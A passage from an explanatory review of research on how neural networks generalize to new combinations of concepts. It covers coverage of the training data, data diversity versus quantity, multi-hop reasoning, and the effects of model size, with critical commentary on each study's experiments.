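To test the predictions outside the simplified setting, the researchers trained small ResNets with ReLU on 3dshapes, a collection of computer-generated pictures of an object in a room. The objects were red or blue cubes and spheres. Their size and orientation varied, and so did the colors of the floor and walls. The researchers built the targets so they could set νy directly, and they repeated each setting with 20 random seeds.

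In the first experiment, νy was 0.01 and the initial variance of the weights ranged from 0.03 to 30. Networks with a larger initial variance reached a lower peak score during training. In the second experiment, νy was 0.25 and the networks had two, four, six or eight blocks of layers. The final score rose with depth, and within the eight-block networks it rose from block to block. These results all agree with the direction the theory predicts, but the theory doesn't predict the size of the effects in such networks. Layer width was the same throughout, so the deeper networks also had more parameters, and the second experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count.

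Recordings from macaque visual cortex also fit the prediction about depth. Yang and colleagues used pictures of boats, tables, fruits and animals, which differ in whether the object is natural and whether it has limbs. Scores for both concepts were about 0.68 higher in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, an earlier stage of visual processing. The comparison covers only two areas, which may differ in many ways besides depth.

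The tests on large pretrained models cover only the effect of nonlinear functions. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta with 24 blocks, the researchers replaced the nonlinear function in one block at a time with a pass-through and measured the shape score right after that block. The score rose or stayed the same in every case.

In the Gemma 4 experiment described earlier, the average score rose from 0.207 to 0.242 and probe accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%. The test set for each bilingual concept had 80 words, so the average gain in accuracy was less than one more correct word per concept. Accuracy fell for only one concept, French versus Spanish, by one word.

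Gemma can have both low scores and high accuracies because the two measures treat differences between words differently. For this test, Yang and colleagues computed the score from the differences within individual word pairs instead of from the means of many inputs, so the peculiarities of each word lower the score. A probe trained on 40 pairs can average out much of this variation. The results support the claim that nonlinear functions weaken shared directions, but not the laws about training, because both models were already fully trained.

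### How far the theory reaches

The equations assume that the readout is always optimal for the current representation. Yang and colleagues compared this with ordinary training, in which both matrices learn at the same rate, using a network with four hidden units and 12 random seeds. With the optimal readout, the score peaked early in training. The score under ordinary training differed at first but later came close to the score with the optimal readout. They conclude that the assumption suits later training but not the earliest phase. The ResNets, which they trained in the ordinary way, are therefore better evidence that initialization affects the peak.

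The symmetry assumptions are also restrictive, because they require the shape, color and interaction vectors to be perpendicular in both the inputs and the targets. The colored shapes in the first section violate this requirement. Their answer is a single number, so all the target components lie on one line.

With more than two concepts, a direction can fail to be shared in many more ways. Ten two-valued concepts give 512 contexts in which to measure the shape direction, and 511 interactions that involve shape. Yang and colleagues studied only two concepts because an earlier proof about networks at the lowest possible loss gave the same result for any number. Whether the laws about the peak and about depth also hold for more than two concepts is an open question.

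The assumption that matters most for under-generalization is that the training data contains every combination. The law describes how parallel the shape directions become when the network is trained on squares and circles in both colors, but it doesn't cover how the network represents a red square if there were none in training. If each combination has its own input axis, training never changes the missing combination's column of W, so the red square keeps its random initial representation.

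## What the training data must cover

That theory assumes complete data, so it leaves open how many combinations can be missing before a model fails on them. Chang and colleagues approach this question by defining coverage using only the training examples and their answers, not the model or training procedure.

### Swapping fragments

Consider a task whose input is three tokens (symbols from a fixed list) and whose answer is one token. A function f₁ turns the first two tokens into an intermediate result, and a function f₂ turns that result and the third token into the answer:

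f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The learner never sees the intermediate result. Suppose its training data is the eight answers in this table, and it must fill in the three question marks.

| First two tokens | Third token 1 | Third token 2 | Third token 3 | Third token 4 | Third token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B | P | Q | R | | |
| C D | P | Q | ? | S | |
| E F | | | ? | S | |
| G H | | | ? | | T |

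The pairs A B and C D have the same answer when followed by 1, and also when followed by 2. They seem interchangeable, so C D 3 should have the same answer as A B 3, which is R. E F shares no context with A B, but it shares the context 4 with C D. Replacing E F with C D, and then C D with A B, turns E F 3 into A B 3, which again gives R. G H shares no context with any other pair, so no replacement connects G H 3 to a known answer.

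Chang and colleagues' definition covers fragments at any positions in the input. A fragment's context is the rest of the input. Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and have the same answer in every context they share. An input belongs to the k-coverage of the data if a chain of swaps between k-equivalent fragments connects it to a training example. The largest k for which this holds measures the strength of the evidence for that input. It is 2 for C D 3 and 0 for G H 3. It is 1 for E F 3 because the fragments swapped in one link of the chain share only one context.

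An answer inferred this way can still be wrong, because E F and C D may agree by accident. With 50 tokens and random functions, two fragments have the same intermediate result about one time in 50. Two fragments with different intermediate results still agree in a given context about one time in 50. A single match is therefore about as likely to be a coincidence as a real equivalence. After two matches and no mismatch, the odds are about 50 to 1 that the equivalence is real.

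### Accuracy rises with the strength of the evidence

To test whether transformers depend on this kind of evidence, Chang and colleagues filled the tables for f₁ and f₂ at random, using 50 tokens. They set aside 30% of the entries in each table. The remaining entries allow about 61,000 different inputs, and they trained a network on 10,000 of these for 50,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The network had the design of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, with 8 layers and 96 million parameters.

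The main test set had 2,000 new inputs whose two steps had both occurred in training, but never together. With as few as 5,000 training examples, all of these inputs were in the 1-coverage, so an ideal learner that needed only one shared context as evidence could try to answer every one. The trained network needed more evidence than that. It reached high accuracy early on inputs with strong evidence, but its accuracy on those with weak evidence lagged behind even after very long training.

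Accuracy stayed at chance on a control set of 2,000 inputs in which at least one of the two steps had never occurred in training. The table entries are random, so an unseen entry could be any of the 50 tokens, and no learner could beat chance. This result is therefore weak evidence about transformers. Differences in accuracy among inputs whose steps both occurred in training are more informative, because the training data contains clues to those answers.

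Frequency could also explain even those differences. A pair of tokens that appears often in training also tends to share more contexts with other pairs, so frequency and evidence rise together, and the comparison by k doesn't separate their effects. Chang and colleagues suggest that weak evidence could explain why language models struggle with rare facts, but they did not test this on natural text.

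### Clusters of interchangeable fragments

Chang and colleagues grouped inputs by intermediate result, measured the cosine gap, and found that this network represents interchangeable pairs similarly, and more so when the evidence is stronger. The clusters formed at the second token, in the lower layers. Inputs outside the coverage did not cluster.

They then checked whether the network uses these representations. They ran it on one input, and again on an input whose first two tokens lead to a different intermediate result and a different answer, t\*. They copied a single activation vector from the second run into the first and measured

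(p_patched − p_clean) / (p_other − p_clean)

where each p is the probability of t\*: in the first run after the copying, in the first run without it, and in the second run. A value near 1 means that this one vector is enough to change the answer to t\*. The effect was strong at the places where the clusters form, and the pattern was similar for weak and strong evidence.

This is stronger evidence than a probe could give. But the test replaces the whole vector, including parts that don't distinguish the clusters, so it shows that the information passes through that point without establishing that tighter clusters cause the better accuracy.

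The clusters would also be easy to miss. A common technique called the logit lens compares an internal vector with the vectors the model uses to output tokens. It did not detect the intermediate results in this network, but it did in one also trained on 2,500 examples of the first step alone, in a task where both steps used the same function. Chang and colleagues made both changes at once, so the comparison doesn't show which one mattered.

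### How much data full coverage takes

We can use the definition to calculate how the data requirement grows with the number of tokens, n. The first two tokens can form n² pairs, and about n of these pairs lead to each intermediate result. If the training set contains N of the n³ possible inputs, each input is in it with probability p = N/n³.

Two pairs with the same intermediate result share any given third token as a context with probability p². They therefore share np² contexts on average. When this number is small, the chance that they share at least k contexts is about (np²)^k, leaving out constants. Each pair has about n possible partners, and it needs at least one partner to be linked to the rest of its group. This requires

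n · (np²)^k ≥ 1

Solving for p and multiplying by n³ gives N ~ n^c, with

c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. Chang and colleagues prove that this much data is enough with high probability, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that when k is at least 2, a learner limited to k-coverage fails on some two-step tasks if it has less data.

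To measure the exponent, they looked for the smallest training set with which a network reached 99% test accuracy within 100 epochs of fitting the training data, using sets of 50 to 200 tokens. The exponent was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data requirement by about 4.8. With 50 tokens, accuracy rose sharply near 20,000 examples, about a third of the inputs available for training. At that size, two interchangeable pairs share between three and four contexts on average.

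The exponent was 2.13 for a network with 68 million parameters and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion, so more parameters did not make the requirement grow more slowly. Mamba, which has a different architecture, also had an exponent within the predicted range.

The measurements match the theory closely, but they are too imprecise to identify a particular k, and the differences between model sizes may be noise. The researchers located each threshold only to within 25%. Over a fourfold range of token counts, an error of that size can shift the exponent by about 0.2, and the predicted range is only 0.5 wide.

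### When one token acts by two routes

In another version of the task, the second token also enters the second step directly:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₂, x₃)

Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. Two pairs with the same intermediate result are now interchangeable only if they also have the same second token. With 50 tokens, each pair is interchangeable with about one other pair, compared with about 50 in the original task.

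As this scarcity suggests, the networks learned the task poorly. Even with 50,000 training examples, they did not reach full accuracy within the usual 100 epochs, and neither the 1.5-billion-parameter network nor Mamba did noticeably better. One network reached an accuracy of 0.96 after 36,000 epochs, but the cosine gap was close to zero when the researchers grouped its representations by intermediate result. The gap was large only when they grouped them by both the intermediate result and the second token.

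This network answers new inputs well without forming an abstraction of the intermediate result. According to premise 1 of the argument in the first section, a model applies what it learned from one input to another only if it represents the two alike in the relevant respect. The premise holds if the relevant respect is interchangeability in the data, since the network did represent the interchangeable pairs alike, but it fails if the relevant respect has to be the concept the task's designer had in mind. We therefore can't predict under-generalization just from the absence of a cluster for a named concept.

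The training data don't determine which intermediate result under one second token corresponds to which under another. For any one second token, renaming all the intermediate results in both tables would leave every answer unchanged. Chang and colleagues describe the missing cluster as a failure to unify the intermediate result, but that seems too harsh, because the answers don't contain the information needed to do so.

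### Writing out the intermediate result

Chain-of-thought supervision, which trains a model to output the intermediate results before the answer, reduced the data requirement. For a task with three steps, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76, so doubling the number of tokens multiplied the requirement by 3.4 instead of 6. The exponents for two, three and five steps became nearly the same. Chang and colleagues interpret this to mean that the supervision turns the task into a series of single steps that the model can learn separately.

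Path ambiguity remained a problem. Accuracy improved but stayed below the perfect score that networks reached on the ordinary two-step task under the same conditions. The representations at the written intermediate result still depended on the second token.

The renaming argument doesn't apply here, because the written token fixes the name of each intermediate result. A representation can reasonably mix the intermediate result with the second token, since the next step needs both. The lower accuracy is a better sign of a shortfall. Chang and colleagues suspect that the data still gives too little evidence that the first token no longer matters once the intermediate result is known, but they did not test this.

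### Questions with more steps

Models often have to combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much more training data a model needs as the number of facts to combine grows. They trained GPT-2-style networks on invented facts, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and on questions that combine them, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" Each fact needed to answer a question is called a hop. The larger of their two datasets had 500 people and 20 relations. The training data included every individual fact, and the test used new questions.

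Training on 20,000 two-hop questions gave 99.9% accuracy on two-hop questions, but training on the same number of three-hop or four-hop questions gave less than 3% accuracy on those tasks. The table gives the smallest tested number of training questions that brought accuracy above 80%.

| Hops | Training questions needed | Possible questions | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 or fewer | 40,000 | at most 50% |
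| 3 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 25% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 16,000,000 | 12.5% |

The networks need far more examples for each added hop, but a smaller share of the examples that exist. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, which fits these numbers. But they tried no smaller training set for two hops, and three points on a coarse grid can't establish the exact form. The growth persisted in a pretrained GPT-2 and in networks of up to 770 million parameters.

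They attribute the growth to the number of possible relation combinations rather than the length of the chain. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, a network learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples, and the number of examples needed rose quickly as they added relations. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two causes. With both relations fixed, the first two hops always lead from a given person to the same other person, so a network could treat them as a single step. The number of possible questions also drops to 40,000, as in the two-hop task.

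The networks that succeeded worked through the chain in order. In a four-hop network, replacing the activations that held the first intermediate person had its strongest effect in the first layer, and for each later person in the chain, the strongest effect came in a deeper layer. To learn this mechanism, a network evidently needed many examples that combined the facts, even if it knew every individual fact.

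The order of the training data mattered a lot. Yao and colleagues trained some networks on two-hop questions first, then added three-hop questions and finally four-hop ones. These networks reached perfect accuracy on four-hop questions with 100,000 four-hop questions and 132,000 shorter ones. This is about an eighth of the number needed when training on four-hop questions alone. Mixing in the same shorter questions from the start helped only modestly. The amount of data a task requires therefore depends partly on the order of training, although it still grew with the number of hops under the staged procedure.

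### Generalization beyond coverage

Coverage limits only learners that rely on swapping interchangeable fragments. In the colored-shapes example from the first section, circle and square have different answers in blue, and blue and red have different answers for circles, so no two fragments are interchangeable. The red square is therefore outside the coverage of the other three cases. The additive model still correctly answers 7 for the red square, because it assumes that each shape and each color contributes a fixed amount.

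Chang and colleagues list two other ways a learner could generalize beyond coverage. It could use a general property of a function, such as the commutativity of addition, to infer 8 + 5 from 5 + 8. The learner could also reuse an operation, applying an entry learned in one step of a task to another step. Their random tables deliberately exclude both, so they can measure the effect of swaps, but their results don't show how often models succeed by other means on natural tasks.

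Models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A", a failure called the Reversal Curse. In Chang and colleagues' account, pattern matching must fail here because no swap leads from the first statement to the second. But web text states many relations in both directions, so a learner could extract reversal as a general property. Wang and Sun found that standard transformers fail to do so, which suggests that they are limited by how they represent the people involved, and not only by missing data.

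### New sequences of familiar functions

Chang and colleagues keep the task fixed and vary its inputs. In a program, arranging familiar functions in a new order changes the task itself. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) studied such changes with small transformers. Each input names a sequence of functions and gives a string of letters to apply them to. The function sequences used for testing do not occur in training.

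One study used six random functions that replace each letter with another, with no two letters sharing a replacement. It trained networks on 80% of the possible sequences of these functions of a given length. Networks trained only on final outputs did well on new strings for those sequences but scored exactly 0% on the remaining sequences, even those with just two functions. Networks trained to write out each intermediate string were nearly perfect.

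The 0% is more informative than the chance-level accuracy on random tables, because here the training data can determine the missing answers. Suppose the sequence "a then b" is missing, but "a then d", "c then d" and "c then b" are present. The functions never send two letters to one. So if "a then d" gives the same result for one letter as "c then d" gives for another, a and c must have produced the same intermediate letter. Therefore "a then b" must give the same output for the first letter as "c then b" gives for the second. The networks did not learn to make this inference, although it is a swap of the kind that Chang and colleagues describe, applied letter by letter. However, there are only six functions, so few contexts support each swap.

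When Pruthi and colleagues added a function that leaves the string unchanged, the networks trained only on final outputs became almost perfect. This function can appear anywhere in a sequence without affecting the result, so most test sequences now had the same effect as some training sequence. The researchers call such sequences equivalent compositions.

The same effect appeared with ordinary string operations, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. In one set of runs with six operations, accuracy was 0.4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training, 10% when half of them did, and 78% when all of them did. A benchmark that counts every new sequence as a new task can therefore greatly overstate how well a model generalizes.

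This result depends on what counts as equivalent. Pruthi and colleagues linked two sequences if their outputs agreed on at least 1% of test strings. When they required 95% agreement, accuracy was 84% even on a split meant to share no equivalents, because many close relatives of the held-out sequences remained in the training data. The 1% threshold avoids that problem, but it merges the sequences into a few large families. Different families tend to end in different operations, so holding out whole families may also change where operations appear.

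That is their other factor, module coverage. It compares how often each function appears at each position in training and in the test:

D = Σ P_test · ln(P_test / P_train)

The sum runs over the functions, and the researchers average D over the positions. D is 0 when the training and test frequencies match. If two functions each fill a position half the time in the test, but 90% and 10% of the time in training, D for that position is about 0.51. A similar measure compares how often pairs of functions appear next to each other. Both measures describe how unfamiliar the test arrangements are overall but, unlike k-coverage, don't determine which individual inputs a learner can answer.

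Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch in positions grew, including for networks that wrote out their intermediate strings. A model that writes out its steps therefore still needs to see each function in varied positions. Mismatches in neighboring pairs mattered less for the random letter functions, except when some pairs were missing from training. On the string operations, networks that wrote out their steps sometimes gave a correct final output after wrong intermediate strings, so a correct answer didn't prove that they had applied the functions in order.

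## Diversity of training data compared with quantity

A model's ability to handle a new combination depends on which combinations its training set contains, and a larger training set doesn't necessarily contain more of them. Data diversity is the number of distinct values, combinations, rules or tasks in the training data, and quantity is the number of examples. The two usually grow together, since a bigger collection of photographs or text also shows more kinds of things. Researchers therefore have to build datasets in which one changes while the other stays fixed to separate their effects.

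### A grid of image combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, did this with images that have two labeled concepts, such as shape and color. If each concept has n values, the combinations form an n × n grid. The training set contains k cells from every row and every column, and the remaining n(n − k) cells are for testing. For example, with ten digits in ten colors and k = 4, each digit appears in four colors during training, and 60 of the 100 combinations are left for testing.

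The researchers trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, with one linear readout per concept. For each run, they kept the checkpoint that did best on the test combinations. This favors the network, so its failures can't be the result of stopping training at a bad time.

With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on the six training combinations. On the other three, digit recognition accuracy fell by about 78%, to below the one in three expected from guessing. This may be because each color appeared with only two of the three digits in training, so a network that uses color to narrow down the digit rules out the right answer. Other concepts carried over much better. For example, accuracy for object hue in 3dshapes fell by 17%.

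To test quantity, the researchers used 7,500 to 30,000 images of the same combinations on two collections, and up to 120,000 on two others. Accuracy on new combinations remained 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. But each shape always had the same color in this experiment (k = 1), so the shape and color labels coincided perfectly, and no number of such images would let a learner distinguish the two. A repetition with k = 2 on MPI3D, a collection of photographs of real objects, is more informative. More images of the same combinations didn't improve accuracy there either.

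The opposite comparison keeps the number of images at 60,000 and changes the number of combinations. On colored digits, accuracy on new combinations was 66.0% when the training set contained 40 of the 100 combinations and 95.1% when it contained 80, even though the larger set of combinations had half as many images of each. A different architecture, a vision transformer, improved from 71.0% to 94.5%.

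### Spurious, decodable and factored features

Uselis and colleagues also examined the representations of networks trained on different shares of the grid. They describe three stages, each covering a range of data diversity, not a period of training.

| Share of combinations in training | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on new combinations | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | Below 80% | Chance | Concepts entangled |
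| 25–75% | 100% | 60–80% | Factored structure begins to appear |
| Above 75% | 100% | Above 90% on most collections | R² above 0.8, concepts nearly perpendicular |

In the first stage, the network relies on spurious features that don't reliably identify the concepts. In the second, a probe trained on all combinations can decode both concepts perfectly, but the network's own readout, which was trained only on the training combinations, still makes many errors on new ones. The representation is close to linearly factored only in the third stage.

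The boundaries between the three stages are less definite than they appear in the table. The table follows the paper's main text, which leaves the range from 10% to 25% unassigned and describes factored structure as emerging in the middle stage. The paper's summary starts the middle stage at 10% and describes it as lacking that structure. The measurements improve steadily with diversity, so the three stages are a convenient way to divide a gradual change. The R² values also aren't comparable with the 0.4 to 0.6 reported earlier for pretrained models, because the later study computed R² differently.

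### Why two combinations per value can be enough

A network that already has a factored representation needs far less diversity. Suppose it represents shape i in color j as uᵢ + vⱼ. With k = 1, the training images reveal only sums such as u₁ + v₁ and u₂ + v₂, and there is no way to split them. With k = 2, the training set contains shape 1 in colors 1 and 2, shape 2 in colors 2 and 3, and so on, until the last shape closes the circle with color 1. The unseen combination of shape 1 and color 3 then follows from three familiar ones:

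(u₁ + v₂) − (u₂ + v₂) + (u₂ + v₃) = u₁ + v₃

The same calculation gave the red square 3 + 6 − 2 = 7, but here it applies to representations instead of answers. Longer chains of this calculation reach all the other cells.

Uselis and colleagues use this to prove that two combinations per value are enough to construct a linear classifier that is right on all the others. They also require the 2n concept vectors to span 2n − 1 dimensions, so that no mixture of other values can imitate a given one. (They call their system of equations full rank, which isn't quite right, since adding a constant vector to every shape and subtracting it from every color leaves all the sums unchanged. The error is harmless because they also center each concept's vectors on zero.)

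With ten values per concept, 20 of the 100 combinations are therefore enough for a network with a perfectly factored representation. The ResNet-50 trained from scratch was trained on 40 combinations and reached only 66.0%. So a network seems to need most of the diversity in its training data to form the representation, and comparatively little to use it.

Large pretrained models may already have formed such a representation. To check, Uselis and colleagues estimated the concept vectors of DINO, CLIP and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 from two combinations per value, then used those vectors to classify new combinations. On each collection, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy for at least one concept, but none was perfect throughout. CLIP did best on color, and DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation.

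New probes on the pretrained models also generalized better when their training data was more diverse. On a collection of irregular colored shapes, a linear probe on CLIP was 61% accurate on new combinations after training on 25% of the grid, and 76% accurate after training on 93%. For the larger DINO model, accuracy rose from 68% to 86%. A probe with two hidden layers reached 95% on DINO after training on 93% of the grid, so some of the information that carries over to new combinations isn't encoded linearly.

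### A rule about repeated symbols

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) studied a rule that depends only on whether symbols repeat. Each prompt has three symbols that demonstrate the rule, followed by the first two symbols of a new sequence that the network must complete. After "cup sun cup key dog", the answer is "key", because the demonstration has the pattern ABA. After "cup sun sun key dog", the pattern is ABB and the answer is "dog". Li and Webb used arbitrary tokens and drew new ones for every prompt, so in the basic task the rule can't be inferred from any single symbol. The network used the GPT-2 Small architecture, with about 86 million parameters.

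The ABA and ABB patterns differ at the third symbol. Li and Webb averaged the network's activations at that position over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts made from the same symbols. They used the difference between the two averages as a direction for the rule. They then gave the network prompts with new symbols and changed its activations at the third symbol in every layer, adding the difference for ABA prompts and subtracting it for ABB prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the network then gives the other rule's answer.

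A flip rate of 100% means that the same direction works whatever the symbols are and that the network's answer depends on that direction. A low flip rate is harder to interpret, because the network could represent the rule at another position or in a form that an average doesn't capture.

| What Li and Webb varied | Flip rate at low diversity | Flip rate at high diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct training prompts | Near 0% with 200 | 100% from 100,000 |
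| Share of symbols tied to one role | Near 0% with all tied | 98% with none tied |
| Number of symbols | 0% with 50, 5% with 100 | Close to 100% from 500 |
| Number of rules, with 100 symbols | 5% with two | 95% with ten |

In the first row, adding prompts also added diversity, so the apparent effect of quantity may be partly an effect of diversity. There were 10,000 symbols to choose from, so practically every additional prompt was a new combination, unlike an additional photograph of a red circle. The networks trained on very few prompts fitted those prompts but failed on new ones, which is ordinary under-generalization.

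In the second row, some symbols could appear only in role A and others only in role B. If every symbol is tied to a role in this way, the third symbol alone reveals the rule, and the network can ignore the first two. Networks trained on fully tied symbols were almost perfect on new prompts of the same kind. Li and Webb then swapped the roles of the two groups of symbols without changing the rule. The networks failed this test with a vocabulary of 100 symbols but passed it with much larger vocabularies. This may be because learning each symbol's role is much harder with 10,000 symbols than with 100, so the networks learned to compare symbols instead.

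Two details weaken the evidence in this row. Li and Webb measured these flip rates on the prompts with exchanged roles, so the flip rate and the accuracy on those prompts are not independent evidence. They also report 98% for untied symbols here but 5% for two rules and 100 untied symbols elsewhere, so the vocabulary, the amount of training or when they measured must have differed.

The last row also changes more than one thing. The two rules are patterns of three symbols, and the ten rules are patterns of five, such as ABCBA. The longer patterns could have contributed to the higher flip rate.

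### Passing ordinary tests without the abstraction

Li and Webb's networks with two rules and 100 symbols answered new prompts correctly, but exchanging the average directions for the two rules changed their answers as expected only 5% of the time. This flip rate rose sharply when Li and Webb continued training long after accuracy had leveled off. With 50 symbols, the rise came after about 6.5 times as much training as the networks needed to reach 95% accuracy. Testing only the networks' answers would not have revealed this change.

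Li and Webb attribute the early solution to first-order statistics, meaning the frequencies of single symbols. This explanation fits the networks with tied roles, but when roles are free, single symbols carry no information about the rule. The network may instead learn a separate detector for each symbol, such as one that responds to "cup" in both first and third place. The experiments don't test this possibility, but it would explain why a larger vocabulary leads to the shared direction sooner, since the network would need 50 detectors for 50 symbols and 10,000 for 10,000 symbols.

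A much smaller network, with about half a million parameters, skipped the early solution on the 50-symbol task. Its flip rate was already 96% when its accuracy leveled off, although it took longer to reach that point than the large network took to solve the task.

### The same signatures without attention

Transformers use attention, which lets each position in a sequence draw on information from other positions and seems well suited to comparing symbols. Li and Webb therefore also trained a multilayer perceptron, a stack of layers without attention, that received all the symbols of a prompt at once. With 10,000 symbols, its flip rate was 100% in all five runs. It reached full accuracy after about 40,000 training steps, while the transformer took about 20,000. Its flip rate also fell as more symbols had fixed roles, and it no longer failed after roles were exchanged when the vocabulary was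 larger.

These results suggest that the training data matters more than the architecture for this task. However, the perceptron does have some helpful structure, since it uses the same initial vector for a symbol wherever the symbol appears. Li and Webb also had to add the rule direction to the perceptron's entire hidden vector, because the perceptron has no separate activations for each position. They did not determine how the perceptron implements the rule.

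The pattern also appeared in a second task, in which a network reads two pairs, such as "Alice friendly Bob tall", and must give the attribute of one of the names. The researchers swapped the directions for "first pair" and "second pair". The flip rate was 23% with five symbols and at or near 100% with larger vocabularies. It fell from 100% to 44% when all symbols were tied to one role.

### One fact in many phrasings

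For language models, diversity includes how many ways the training text states a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained a GPT-2-style network on the biographies, then trained it further on questions about half the people. They tested it with the same questions about the other half.

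| Text about each person | Accuracy on questions |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five wordings in the same order | 41% |
| Five orders of the same sentences | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

Every network trained for 80,000 steps, so each processed the same amount of text. A network with one biography per person trained on each biography about 540 times, and a network with five per person trained on each about 108 times. The facts were also the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of how the text expresses them.

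The network trained on one biography per person memorized the biographies, predicting the next token with over 99% accuracy. A larger network with 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also had close to zero accuracy on the questions.

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find where in a biography the network's representation begins to contain a fact. When the training data had one biography per person, a probe for the employer was about 2% accurate until just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The network evidently predicted the employer from the whole preceding text, including the birth date and the university, instead of from the person's name alone. A question contains only the person's name, so this shallow pattern is useless for answering it. With five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probe was almost perfect as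 soon as the person's name had appeared.

The first network's one partial success fits this explanation, since it answered 33% of the questions about birth dates, which always came directly after the name. Accuracy also improved without rewording when Allen-Zhu and Li included the questions about half of the people in the initial training instead of adding them later. It was 86.6% on the other half, even with one biography per person.

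Later work supports the main finding. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses similar biographies and finds that random sentence order is crucial and some variety in wording is also necessary. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) compares kinds of variety at a fixed number of training tokens. Texts that approach the same knowledge from different conceptual angles worked better than paraphrases, and paraphrases helped less when each training step processed more examples.

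### Changing only the combinations

In the biography experiments, more variety also means more sentences for the network to learn. Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, removed this difference. They trained small transformers on 100 invented facts, each a pair of tokens, and ten templates. A template specifies the statistics of the filler tokens and the two positions where the fact's tokens go. Each fact appeared in one template at the lowest diversity and in nine at the highest. Every fact and every template was about equally frequent at all levels, and only their combinations changed.

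The networks always learned to recall facts in the templates where they had appeared. When templates placed the facts at different positions, networks trained on one or two templates per fact mostly failed at recall in other templates, and longer training did not help. When all templates used the same positions, low diversity only delayed success, probably because the network could find the facts at a fixed position. Networks with 1, 4 and 10 layers all failed at recall at the lowest diversity.

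High diversity slowed learning. After about 3,000 steps, networks with an intermediate number of templates per fact had the best recall in new templates. By 16,000 steps, those with the most templates had caught up. A researcher who ran only a short experiment could therefore wrongly conclude that high diversity is harmful.

Behnia and colleagues then tested whether the failure lay in the representation or the readout. They froze the representation of a network trained on low-diversity data and retrained its readout on diverse data, with little improvement. A new readout trained on low-diversity data performed perfectly when it used the frozen representation of a network trained on high-diversity data. However, in networks that learned from low-diversity data, supplying well-trained input embeddings or attention patterns restored recall only when combined with a well-trained readout.

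### Do diverse data only bring test cases nearer?

A model could produce many of these results without abstraction. Diverse training data includes more cases that resemble each test case, so a model that answers by resemblance would also improve. In the image grid, an unseen combination shares a value with 2k training combinations, so the number of similar cases grows with k. In the string-function experiments of Pruthi and colleagues, accuracy depended heavily on whether a test sequence had an equivalent in training, which shows how large such an effect can be.

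Uselis and colleagues provide a partial answer. When they raised n and kept k fixed, accuracy improved on four image collections, even though each unseen combination had the same number of such neighbors. But they spread the n values evenly over each concept's range, so a higher n also put neighboring hues or sizes closer together. The collection of colored digits showed the improvement too, although digits have no such range.

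In Behnia and colleagues' experiments with frozen representations, the same low-diversity data led to perfect recall with one representation and failure with another. This result is a weaker answer than it appears, because the successful representation came from a network trained with nine of the ten templates for each fact. That network had already been trained on most of the combinations later used as tests.

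Li and Webb's vocabulary experiment is more convincing because its test prompts are further from the training prompts. The training set always had 2 million distinct prompts. With 50 symbols, this is about 18% of all possible prompts, and a typical test prompt differs from about 33 training prompts in only one of its four symbols. With 10,000 symbols, the training set contains about one in ten billion possible prompts, and hardly any test prompt is that close to a training prompt. The flip rate nevertheless rose from 0% to about 100%. The skeptic could define resemblance only by how symbols repeat, regardless of which symbols occur, but a network that compares prompts in this way already has the abstraction.

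Varied training data also helped language models answer questions about facts they had been trained on. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of 100,000 other people, whom they call celebrities, to the training data. The original people's single biographies were unchanged, and the additional training used only questions about celebrities, yet accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), repeating the same statement of a fact left a large accuracy gap on questions about it, and varied examples narrowed the gap to 3–4 points. Those examples included implications of the fact, which could resemble the test questions, but training on 24 varied recall and paraphrase prompts, without any worked applications, also helped the model use the fact.

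Added text still helps more when its form resembles that of the original text. The celebrity biographies helped less when their sentences were in random order and the original people's biographies had a fixed order. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced the celebrity biographies with ordinary books and Wikipedia articles, the network still struggled to answer questions about the original people.

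## How model size helps and hinders

In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a larger network did no better on uniform biographies, so size alone doesn't make up for a lack of variety in the data. But a network that is too small may be unable to form an abstraction from any data, while one that is too large, according to a common argument, doesn't need to. Both claims depend on what a larger network has more of.

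### Storage, dimensions and depth

A larger network usually has more parameters, which can store more bits. Its layers are wider, so more concept directions can be perpendicular to one another. It often also has more layers, so it can compute more steps in sequence. "Capacity" sometimes refers to all three, but figures in bits per parameter measure only storage.

A network can have plenty of parameters but too little width or depth. An encoder with a million parameters can store millions of bits, but if it turns each picture into only two numbers, a linear readout can't tell apart all combinations of three two-valued concepts. A wider representation solves that problem. But if the representation encodes color and shape separately, a linear readout needs another nonlinear layer, not more width, to separate red squares and blue circles from red circles and blue squares.

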